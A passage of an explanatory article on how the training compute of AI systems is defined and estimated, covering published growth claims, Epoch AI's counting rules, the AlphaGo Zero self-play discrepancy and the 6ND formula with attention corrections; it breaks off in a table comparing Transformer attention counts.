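# How much more compute frontier AI systems use than systems of ten years earlier, and how the estimates are made

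## What training compute is and what has been claimed about its growth

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computer chips carry out to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It is one of the few inputs to AI development that outsiders can quantify. AlexNet, the University of Toronto image-recognition system that started the modern AI boom in 2012, took about 470 million billion operations to train. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 500 million billion billion, roughly a billion times as many. Both figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

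Developers seldom report how much training compute they used. According to *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, none of the prize-winning papers at three large AI conferences in 2021 reported it unambiguously. Most figures in circulation are therefore later estimates, which depend on what the estimator decided to count.

### How training uses computation

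A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a prediction of what the photograph shows or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next word. This computation from input to output is called the forward pass.

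Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the guesses are useless. To improve them, the training program compares each output with the right answer and measures the error. In the backward pass, it works through the layers in reverse and calculates whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or reduce the error, and by how much. It then updates the parameters, shifting each one a little in the direction that reduces the error. The cycle repeats with new batches of examples, often millions of times.

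Training compute is easy to count in principle. In the forward pass, each connection in the network needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, gives the rule of thumb that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, for a total of six per connection for every training example. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and its makers ran through their whole set of 1.2 million images 90 times. Multiplying these three numbers together, and then by six, gives a little under 500 million billion operations.

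Each of these operations is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store numbers with a decimal point. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026) imagines a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth pressed the key once a second without stopping, they would need about two billion years to do the operations used to train Grok 4.

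### Amounts, speeds and logarithmic scales

A FLOP is a unit of computational work, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games. Each had a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying their combined top speed by the training time in seconds, and then by the share of that speed they actually reached, gives the total FLOP used in training.

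Many authors write "FLOPs" for the amount of computation and "FLOPS" for its speed, which are easy to confuse because they differ only in the case of the last letter. Others measure the amount in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at a million billion operations per second, or about 100 billion billion FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) popularised the unit and likened it to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time.

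Training compute figures are hard to read when written out in words, so the field uses scientific notation, in which 5e26 means 5 × 10²⁶, or 5 followed by 26 zeros. To divide two such numbers, one divides the leading digits and subtracts the exponents. For example, Grok 4's 5e26 divided by AlexNet's 4.7e17 is about 1e9, or a billion. Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. The Perceptron, an early learning machine from 1958, took 7e5 (700,000) FLOP to train, and *Please Report Your Compute* puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, at up to 3e25, almost twenty orders of magnitude more.

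Charts of training compute have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by ten, because a linear axis would squash all but the largest values together near the bottom. On a linear chart ten metres tall with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, would sit about six millimetres above the bottom, and AlexNet would be too low to see. On a logarithmic axis, something that grows by the same factor every year traces a straight line. A steeper line means faster growth, and a bend means that the growth rate has changed.

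Growth of five times a year is the same as a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Small differences between annual rates compound into large ones. Over ten years, growth of four times a year multiplies compute by about one million, and growth of five times a year multiplies it by nearly ten million.

A logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. If each step on the axis is a factor of ten, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three sits only about half a step from its true place, on a chart that may have a dozen steps. An error of that size hardly affects the slope of a long trend, but it can make the ratio between two particular systems wrong by a factor of three.

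### Which computing power?

"The computing power of an AI system" can refer to at least four things, and they grow at different speeds.

An AI system's compute usually means the computation used to train it. But a finished model also needs computation, called inference, every time somebody uses it. In 2018 OpenAI believed that inference already accounted for most neural-network computation.

The phrase can also refer to the speed of one chip. By Suleyman's figures, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, the A100, performs 312 trillion FLOP/s and its B200 of 2024 performs 2,250 trillion, a sevenfold gain in four years. Training compute that grows fivefold a year grows 625-fold over the same period, so faster chips explain only a small part of that growth. The rest must come from using more chips, running them for longer and keeping them busier.

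Finally, it may mean a stock of chips, such as all those in one data centre or all those one company owns. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. The dashboard also gives growth rates of 2.5 times a year for the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter and 5 times a year for the compute used in training runs. Using one rate in place of the other in a ten-year projection would produce an error of a factor of about a thousand.

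Most published comparisons look at the training run because, as OpenAI explained in 2018, it thought the compute used to train a single model was the available measure most likely to track how powerful the best models are. A company with twice as many chips cannot necessarily train a model twice as large, because only so many chips can usefully work on one job at once. *Please Report Your Compute* also recommends the FLOP of the final training run as the standard measure, though it says that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous. Those experiments use a substantial amount of compute. According to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of companies' spending on computation for research and development.

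### The main claims, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI published the first widely quoted figure on 16 May 2018. The lab reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If compute had kept pace with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold. The 300,000-fold figure compares AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

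The supporting numbers changed slightly after publication, but the 300,000-fold figure did not. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, quotes what seems to be the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with a Moore's Law doubling time of 18 months, which would have produced a twelvefold rise. OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three. Even if the first and last estimates had each been off by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the rise would still have been more than 30,000-fold.

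*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) describes the older experiment as six years back, which is about right counting from the article's date. But the two systems date from September 2012 and October 2017, five years apart. A 300,000-fold rise means growth of about 12 times a year over five years, or about 8 times a year over six. Growth did not continue at either rate.

A larger problem is that Epoch AI's current table of systems puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 6.5e20 FLOP, about two hundred times lower than the 1.4e23 FLOP implied by OpenAI's ratio. Using the lower figure would cut the ratio to about 1,400. The lower figure probably leaves out the games that AlphaGo Zero simulated to produce training data. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that these simulations used most of the system's training compute, and treated the system as an outlier large enough to distort the overall trend.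 This explanation is an inference from the two figures, but it is hard to see what else could account for so large a gap.

OpenAI did not continue its survey, and Epoch AI now compiles most of these estimates. Its database began as the dataset for an academic paper on compute trends and now covers more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. Epoch AI uses the training compute published by a model's developer when it can. Otherwise it estimates the figure and labels how far off the estimate may be. Two of its terms are used throughout the subject. A notable model is one that advanced the state of the art, received over 1,000 citations, was historically important or was widely used. A frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Far fewer models qualify as frontier than as notable.

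In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that the training compute of models released from 2010 to May 2024 was best described as growing by a factor of four to five each year. The researchers found similar rates when they looked separately at notable models, frontier models, and the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI's rate is less than half the yearly factor that OpenAI announced in 2018. Both yearly rates come from the slope of a line fitted to many systems, whereas OpenAI's 300,000-fold ratio compares only two.

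On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI makes a narrower claim, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Elsewhere it gives that rate a 90% interval of four to six. The claim does not cover systems for playing games or recognising images. The dashboard's newest evidence is also older than the dashboard itself. Epoch AI puts the total rise since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which would take a little under six years at that rate, so the estimate reaches only to about the end of 2025. The largest training run for which it has published an estimate is still that of Grok 4, from July 2025.

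### The trillion-fold claim

The most dramatic published figure comes from Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI. In April 2026 he wrote that training compute for frontier models had grown by a trillion times since DeepMind's founding, from 1e14 FLOP for early deep learning models to over 1e26 for the largest models of 2025. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure covers about 15 years, so it doesn't show how today's systems compare with those of ten years earlier.

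The trillion-fold figure covers fifteen years. Because growth of this kind multiplies, scaling the figure to ten years reduces the exponent by a third, rather than the total. Twelve orders of magnitude in fifteen years is eight in ten years, so the same pace over a decade would give a 100-million-fold increase, which is smaller by a factor of 10,000.

The estimated growth rate also depends on which 2010 system is the starting point. In Epoch AI's table, the 2010 system nearest to Suleyman's 1e14 is a small vision network from the University of Montreal, at 3.5e14 FLOP. The largest is a language model from Johns Hopkins University, at 5.4e16, about 150 times as much. Grok 4 used 1.4 trillion times as much compute as the Montreal network and about 9 billion times as much as the Johns Hopkins model. Suleyman does say that his lower figure is for "early deep learning models", but he compares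 a modest system of 2010 with the largest of 2025 and describes the result as growth at the frontier. Comparing the largest systems of both years gives growth of about 4.7 times a year, well within Epoch AI's range, while starting from the Montreal network gives 6.3 times a year.

In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, a shorter version of the essay that MIT Technology Review ran on the same day, Suleyman (2026) writes that the amount of "training data" grew a trillion times, from 1e14 to over 1e26 flops. The unit shows that he meant compute, but a reader who did not know what a flop was would think the amount of data had grown that much. Data is the text or images that a network trains on, and it is measured in words, tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) or pictures. For a typical language model, compute is six times the number of parameters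 times the number of training tokens, so a developer can raise it a hundredfold by building a bigger model without adding any text. The article also forecasts another thousandfold rise by the end of 2028 in "effective compute", which is different from both.

Checking such a claim requires compute figures for the newer and older systems, the number of years between them, and a rule for what counts as training compute. OpenAI supplied all of these in 2018, so readers can see where a later estimate departs from its own. Suleyman gave both figures and the years but named neither system. A rate such as "five times a year since 2020" doesn't identify any systems, so readers have to consult the data to find out which models determine the trend. The rule for what counts is most often left unstated, and as AlphaGo Zero suggests, it can change a result by a factor of hundreds.

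## Deciding which computation to count

Besides training the model it releases, a laboratory usually uses its chips to train small trial versions, restart failed runs, and generate text or games for the model to learn from. The model may also build on an older one that somebody else trained. An estimator has to decide how much of this work to count as the model's training compute. Epoch AI's decisions matter most because most published comparisons rely on its database.

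### Epoch AI's rules

Epoch AI counts only the final training run, the one that produced the released model. Developers often train a system several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, but their papers often omit these trials. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues therefore recorded only final runs in the dataset that grew into Epoch's database. This rule excludes many small experiments but probably few full repeats of the largest runs, which are too expensive to do twice. Sevilla and colleagues note that after training GPT-3, OpenAI found that it had filtered the training data incorrectly, but did not retrain the model because of the expense.

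Many models start from a base model, which has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the total for every model built on it. For example, Google's Flan-PaLM is its PaLM language model with some further training on instructions, and Epoch AI lists both at 2.5e24 FLOP. Counting only the further training would make one of the largest models of 2022 look small. Under this rule, the same operations appear in many entries, so adding up the database would not give a total for the industry.

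Researchers call such further training fine-tuning, and Epoch AI records it in a separate column. Training counts as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way, or if it clearly uses an already trained model in a distinct phase. Read literally, this definition also covers much of today's reinforcement learning (RL), in which a language model attempts problems and the training program adjusts the model based on the scores. Developers rely heavily on RL to train models that reason through problems, so the choice of column for RL matters.

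The entries suggest that the main total sometimes includes RL. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying RL to the base version of its V3 model, and the table lists 4.0e24 FLOP for R1 and 3.4e24 for V3. Alibaba made QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B in much the same way, but the table lists 3.5e24 FLOP for both. Alibaba's RL may have used too little compute to change the second digit.

A chip can store a number at a precision of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and it works faster with fewer bits. Epoch AI counts each operation as one FLOP regardless of precision. Developers typically used 32 bits before 2019 and now mostly use 16 or 8, so each operation in a modern run handles fewer bits than it did ten years ago. Weighting operations by their number of bits would cut a ten-year ratio by a factor of two to four.

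Epoch AI also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, to match how chip makers state top speeds. Some authors, and some of the software that measures a network's operations, count the pair as one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Mixing the two conventions makes a compute ratio wrong by a factor of two, which is small compared with the difference between the published figures for AlphaGo Zero.

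### AlphaGo Zero, counted two ways

Epoch AI gives 6.5e20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* implies 1.4e23. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 calculation by Alex Lyzhov that also conflicts with Epoch's figure. In it, GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2e23 FLOP, taking GPT-3's compute as 3.1e23. DeepMind published enough detail to recalculate the figure for AlphaGo Zero.

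AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves against itself. To choose a move, the program simulates possible continuations of the game and runs its neural network to judge each new position it reaches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used 1,600 of these simulations for every move. This search finds better moves than the network would alone. The training program then adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search found, and the improved network plays the next games.

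The final version trained for about 40 days, updating its parameters 3.1 million times with 2,048 board positions per update. Converting this to FLOP requires the number of operations in a single forward pass. The network has 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers, which apply small filters at every point of the 19 × 19 board. With 256 three-by-three filters per layer, one layer takes 2 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 361 operations, or about 0.43 billion, and all 80 layers take 3.4e10 FLOP. The width of 256 is an assumption, though Silver and colleagues give the same width for the earlier AlphaGo Lee.

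Since a forward and a backward pass together cost about three forward passes, the updates took:

3.4e10 FLOP × 3 × 2,048 positions × 3.1 million updates ≈ 6.5e20 FLOP

This is Epoch AI's figure to two digits. But the program also had to play the 29 million games that supplied the positions. At about 200 moves a game, playing them took:

29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.4e10 FLOP ≈ 3.2e23 FLOP

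Playing the games took about 500 times as much computation as the updates. The 29 million games contain about 5.8 billion moves, and the updates used 6.3 billion positions, so the program learned from each position about once on average. Producing a position took 1,600 forward passes, while learning from it took the equivalent of three.

The number of moves per game is the least certain input. Silver and colleagues let the program resign games that it was clearly losing, which shortened them. They also ended any game that reached 722 moves. If the average were 100 moves, the games would have taken 1.6e23 FLOP, close to OpenAI's figure. No plausible game length brings the total near 6.5e20 FLOP.

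The hardware figures also suggest that playing the games took more computation than the updates. Silver and colleagues report about 0.4 seconds per move. At that speed, a single machine would need some 74 years to play 5.8 billion moves, so finishing in 40 days would take about 670 machines. The updates ran on 64 GPUs.

Two smaller computations could also be counted. After every 1,000 updates, the program tested the new network in 400 games against the best version so far. DeepMind had also done a three-day run with a network half as deep and used the result to tune the search for the longer run.

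| Computation | Amount | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the final run | 6.3 billion positions | 6.5e20 |
| Self-play games in the final run | 29 million games | 3.2e23 |
| Games to test new versions | about 1.2 million games | 1.3e22 |
| Games in the smaller run | 4.9 million games | 2.7e22 |

Epoch AI seems to have changed its figure for AlphaGo Zero at some point. Sevilla and colleagues listed AlphaGo Zero among the systems that set a record for training compute. At 6.5e20 it could not have set one, because the current table lists GNMT, a Google translation system from the year before, at 6.6e21. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has three entries, dated June 2024 to July 2025, and none mentions AlphaGo Zero.

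The most likely explanation is that somebody literally applied Epoch AI's standard formula, which has no term for producing the training examples. The changelog doesn't confirm this, but the match to two digits is good evidence for it.

One argument for the lower figure is that a Go system's games are its data, so only the compute used to learn from them should count. AlexNet's 4.7e17 FLOP likewise cover only learning from photographs that people had taken and labelled, not producing them. DeepMind also trained a Go network of the same design on human games, and for that network the updates were all of the training compute.

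The case for including the games is stronger, however. Within its first day of training, the self-taught network beat the one trained on human games. Nobody could have collected the self-play games beforehand, because each batch came from a network that earlier updates had improved. DeepMind's computers generated the games during the run, and the network had nothing else to learn from.

### Attempts and synthetic text in language models

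Language models now generate some of their own training material too, but this takes a smaller share of the computation than it did in AlphaGo Zero. Generating a token takes about one forward pass, and learning from it takes the equivalent of three. If an RL program trains the model on every attempt it makes, producing the attempts accounts for a quarter of the computation. If it trains the model on only one attempt in ten, the share is a little over three quarters. Leaving out the attempts would therefore understate the RL phase by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 4.3, compared with 500 for AlphaGo Zero, and would understate the model's total by less.

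It is harder to decide whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, because the data usually comes from a different model. Suppose a developer trains a new model entirely on text generated by another model of the same size, and uses each token once. Generating the text adds a third to the compute. If the generating model were ten times larger, generating the text would take more than three times as much computation as the training.

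Epoch AI's guide includes pretrained models "used as components" in the count. A model that only writes training text for a new model is not a component of it, so its computation seems to fall outside the count. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis by Denain and Wu (2026), likewise groups synthetic data generation with research rather than with the final run.

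Another company may have done some of the computation behind a model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. An estimate of MiniMax's training compute leaves out both the compute used to generate Claude's responses and the much larger amount used to train Claude.

### How evenly the entries follow the rules

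Epoch AI's table has one number per system and no breakdown, so readers can only check the entries against other information, with mixed results.

Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, at 1.9e21 FLOP, three times as much as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Lee's networks had only 12 convolutional layers each, so reaching that total through updates alone would have taken over 100 billion positions, about twenty times as many as AlphaGo Zero used. Epoch AI probably estimated the figure from chips and training time, a method that counts everything the chips did, including any games they played.

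The same seems to be true of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, at 1.1e23 FLOP. DeepMind trained each of its twelve agents for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, which at a third of top speed comes to roughly 6e22 FLOP. In the table, AlphaStar used 170 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but Sevilla and colleagues quote rough outside estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost more, at $35 million compared with $12 million for AlphaStar. If its self-play games are included, AlphaGo Zero used about three times as much compute as AlphaStar, which is close to the ratio of the costs.

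An image-recognition network from Google Brain shows the opposite problem. In 2016, researchers there used a program to design and train 12,800 candidate networks in search of the best one. OpenAI's 2018 calculation counted all of them, for a total of 1.9e21 FLOP, or about 1.5e17 per candidate. Epoch AI lists 2.2e21 FLOP for the same system, so its figure must also include the search. A language network that Google Brain published the same day, and found by a similar search, is listed at 1.0e16 FLOP, which probably covers only the finished network. Counting only the final training run would reduce the image network's figure by a factor of thousands.

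It is unclear whether the table's figure of 6.7e22 for OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 largely by playing itself, includes the computation used to play those games. The figure for Grok 4 is 5.0e26, which is 1.5e26 more than the figure for Grok 3, released by xAI five months earlier. RL could explain the increase, but it is also unclear whether the total includes the computation used for the model's attempts.

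Counting different kinds of computation for the old and new systems can obscure the growth that a ratio is supposed to measure. Dividing Grok 4's compute by Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which omits the self-play games, gives about 770,000. Including them gives about 1,600. The two systems are less than eight years apart, so the first ratio implies growth of 5.8 times a year and the second 2.6 times. Leaving out the compute that generated the older system's data inflates the ratio, while counting the compute spent on its failed candidates shrinks it. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because a ten-year ratio relies on one old system, and the estimator may pick one whose compute was badly counted.

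### What the final run leaves out

Even a perfectly consistent count of final runs is a poor measure of the compute used to develop a model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with all spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

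For the two Chinese companies, they then estimated the cost of the final runs. They took the training compute of each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and divided it by the computation one Nvidia H800 chip does in an hour. They multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed that pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, achieves 15 to 35% of the H800's top speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s. On these assumptions, a run of 1e24 FLOP costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. To include this uncertainty in the result, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. They also matched each spending period to models released a quarter later, since companies pay for the computation months before a release.

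| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | All R&D compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu count post-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as part of the final runs, so it does not explain the gap.

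The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai reported only what it paid outside suppliers, not the cost of its own machines, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The assumption about RL is also uncertain, since Denain and Wu put the share of top speed that chips reach during RL at 5 to 20% in their main text and at 1 to 10% in their appendix.

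These shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or while researchers look for bugs. If OpenAI's research used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 18% of the operations, and the total would be 5.7 times the final-run figure, not ten times. Most of the computation would still happen outside the final runs, but the multiple is uncertain.

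Multiplying Grok 4's compute by ten would not give a reliable estimate of the total compute used to develop it, because the shares cover all the models that a company released in a period, and one experiment can inform several models. Companies also learn from each other's results. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier could skip many experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test the idea properly.

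Counting all development compute instead of only the final run changes the ten-year ratio only if the final run's share of the total has changed. If that share fell from a half to a tenth, for example, the ratio for development compute would be five times the ratio for final runs. Denain and Wu's figures begin in 2024, so they can't show whether the share changed over the decade. AlphaGo Zero's test games and smaller run add only about 13% to its self-play compute, but Silver and colleagues were describing their results, not their laboratory's budget, so many other experiments could be missing.

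### Using one boundary for both systems

Anyone comparing two systems should decide which computation to count before looking up either number, then apply the same boundary to both. A sensible boundary includes all the computation used to produce the released parameters: training the base model, fine-tuning, RL attempts and any games the system played against itself to learn. Computation spent on earlier experiments, abandoned runs and text written by other models belongs in a separate estimate, because so few developers disclose it.

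When an entry has no breakdown, the estimator can calculate how much the missing detail could change the ratio. Suppose Grok 4's figure leaves out RL attempts and the whole 1.5e26 increase over Grok 3 came from RL updates. Including the attempts would add between 0.5e26 and 5e26 FLOP, depending on how many the training program used. Grok 4's ratio to AlphaGo Zero, with AlphaGo Zero's games counted, would then be between 1,700 and 3,100 instead of 1,600. Even the top of that range is hundreds of times smaller than the 770,000 given by the table's figures for both systems.

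## Estimating compute from published details

An outsider can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to calculate the number of operations from the size of the network and the amount of data it trained on. The other is to calculate it from the number of chips, their type and how long they ran. OpenAI used both methods for its 2018 survey, and Epoch AI still does. A few developers publish enough for an outsider to try both on the same model and compare the results.

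### Six operations per parameter per token

For language models, the count usually comes down to a formula that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula is called 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition in the forward pass. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, one for each input-output pair, so its forward pass takes 2 million FLOP per token.

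The other four come from the backward pass, which computes two sets of results for each layer. The first set is how the error would change with each parameter, and the training program uses it to adjust the parameters. The second is how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, and the calculation for the previous layer starts from it. Each set takes a million multiplications and a million additions, as many as the forward pass.

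Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is an easy case. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives the same figure. That doesn't confirm the formula, since Meta probably used it too.

In 6ND, the amount of data matters as much as the size of the model. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to several small open models. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7e24 FLOP. That is over five times the compute used to train GPT-3, a far larger model.

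### When the factor is not six

The factor of six depends on the assumption that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Hobbhahn and Sevilla (2021) of Epoch AI calculated that the ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1, and measured it on small test networks.

The ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute is lowest in a network's first layer. Because no layer comes before it, the program can skip calculating gradients for its inputs, and the backward pass takes only as much compute as the forward pass. Hobbhahn and Sevilla tested a network with nearly all its parameters in the first layer, and the ratio approached 1:1 as they made the batches larger. The ratio is highest when a network learns from very few examples at a time. After each batch, the program updates every parameter, which takes at least two FLOP per parameter. If the batch is a single example, this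 takes as much compute as another forward pass and brings the ratio to 3:1.

Neither exception matters for a large language model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so the first layer is a tiny part of the whole. Meta updated the parameters with a method called Adam, which Hobbhahn and Sevilla count as about 18 FLOP per parameter for each batch. Processing a batch took about 96 million FLOP per parameter for most of the training, when each batch held 16 million tokens.

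The exceptions that affect a ten-year comparison mostly involve older systems. Before 2017, most neural translation systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. For these, Epoch AI's 2022 guide multiplies the compute for the forward pass by 3.5 instead of 3, which raises the estimate by 17%.

Convolutional networks need a much larger correction because they apply the same filter at many points of an image or board, using each parameter many times. One layer of AlphaGo Zero has about 0.59 million parameters but takes 0.43 billion FLOP per forward pass, or 722 FLOP per parameter. Applying 6ND to such a network, with board positions in place of tokens, would underestimate its compute by a factor of 361. Epoch AI therefore counts connections, which are equal in number to the parameters only if the network uses each parameter once per example.

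Chips sometimes also do work that the formula leaves out. The backward pass reuses the forward pass's intermediate results, which may not all fit in memory, so some programs discard them and run the forward pass again. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan et al., 2021) counts this recomputation, so each token takes as much compute as four forward passes instead of three, which raises the total by a third. Most estimates leave it out because the repeated pass saves memory without training the model any further. Meta trained Llama 3 without this recomputation on texts of up to 8,192 tokens.

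### Which parameters and tokens to count

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network picks a few of them to process each token. The other experts do no multiplications for that token, so N should include only the active parameters. Epoch AI, *ÜberWeb* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) all follow this rule. Developers often advertise the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory a model needs but is a poor guide to training compute.

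A model's embedding table also adds parameters without adding operations, because the model only looks up the table's row of numbers for each token it reads. Kaplan and colleagues leave the table out of N. Beam's developers leave it out too, but they include the output layer, which multiplies the model's final numbers by a table of the same size to score every possible next token. In Llama 3.1 405B, an embedding table holds about 2 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the total, so counting it hardly changes the estimate. It matters more for small models with large vocabularies, where the table is a larger share of the parameters.

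D is the number of tokens processed, which is larger than the dataset if the developer goes through the data more than once. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single-cell biology, defines D as the total over all passes and points out that using more GPUs can shorten training without changing D. If a paper doesn't state the number of passes, an analyst can multiply the number of updates by the number of tokens in each batch to get D.

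### The cost of attention

Nearly all language models are Transformers, a type of network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). In a step called attention, each token draws information from other tokens in the text. Attention requires operations that don't depend on the number of parameters, so 6ND doesn't include them.

*CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives the missing term. Let S be the length of the text in tokens, d the number of values that represent each token, and L the number of layers. In each layer, comparing one token with all S tokens takes 2Sd FLOP, and combining information from them takes another 2Sd. The backward pass triples the total to 12Sd. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so half of this computation is unnecessary. That leaves 6Sd per token in each layer, or 6SdL per token for the whole network.

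A standard Transformer with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters. For texts of S tokens, attention therefore adds a fraction S ÷ (12d) to the 6ND estimate, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, d is 16,384, so attention adds about 4% with texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% with texts of 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta used.

Some estimates don't halve the attention term. For Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia gives 2.17e16 FLOP per text of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than 6ND and about what counting every comparison gives. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) notes that attention's share is usually larger in small models because d is smaller. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports that a fuller count is 12% above 6ND for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13% above for the 13-billion-parameter version. Attention came to only about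 2% of the operations for Beam, whose developers packed several documents into one text but let each token attend only to its own document.

Attention takes more compute on longer texts, so Meta trained on short texts first and added a stage with longer ones at the end. That stage used about 800 billion tokens, apparently on top of the 15.6 trillion. The CWM formula gives 1.9e24 to 3.2e24 FLOP for it, depending on how many of the texts were full length. Leaving this stage out makes the estimate 5 to 8% too low.

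Some developers add up the operations in each part of the network instead of using the 6ND shortcut. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74e24 FLOP by this method for the open model of the same name, which has 70 billion parameters. For comparisons across ten years, 6ND is accurate enough unless a model trained mostly on very long texts.

### The 2017 Transformer, layer by layer

The original Transformer, built for translation, has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation, with six layers in each. Every layer has one feed-forward block, which consists of two ordinary layers that widen each token's 1,024 values to 4,096 and narrow them again. Encoder layers also have one attention block and decoder layers have two, so the network has 18 attention blocks and 12 feed-forward blocks in total. A final output layer computes a score for each of about 30,000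 possible tokens.

Epoch AI uses this network as its worked example. A feed-forward block takes 2 × 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 FLOP per token, or about 17 million. The output layer takes 2 × 1,024 × 30,000, or about 61 million. For an attention block, Epoch AI arrives at 2.6 million. The forward pass adds up to 3.1e8 FLOP. The largest version trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so the total is:

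3.1e8 FLOP × 3 × 25,000 tokens × 300,000 steps ≈ 7.0e18 FLOP

The figure for the attention blocks looks too low. Each block has 16 parts, called heads. A head takes in all 1,024 values for each token and works with 64 internally, but Epoch AI assumes that it takes in only 64. Correcting this more than triples the compute estimated for attention.

| Part of the network | Epoch AI's count (FLOP per token) | With 1,024 inputs per head |
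|---|---|---|
| 18 attention blocks | 4.6e7 | 1.5e8 |
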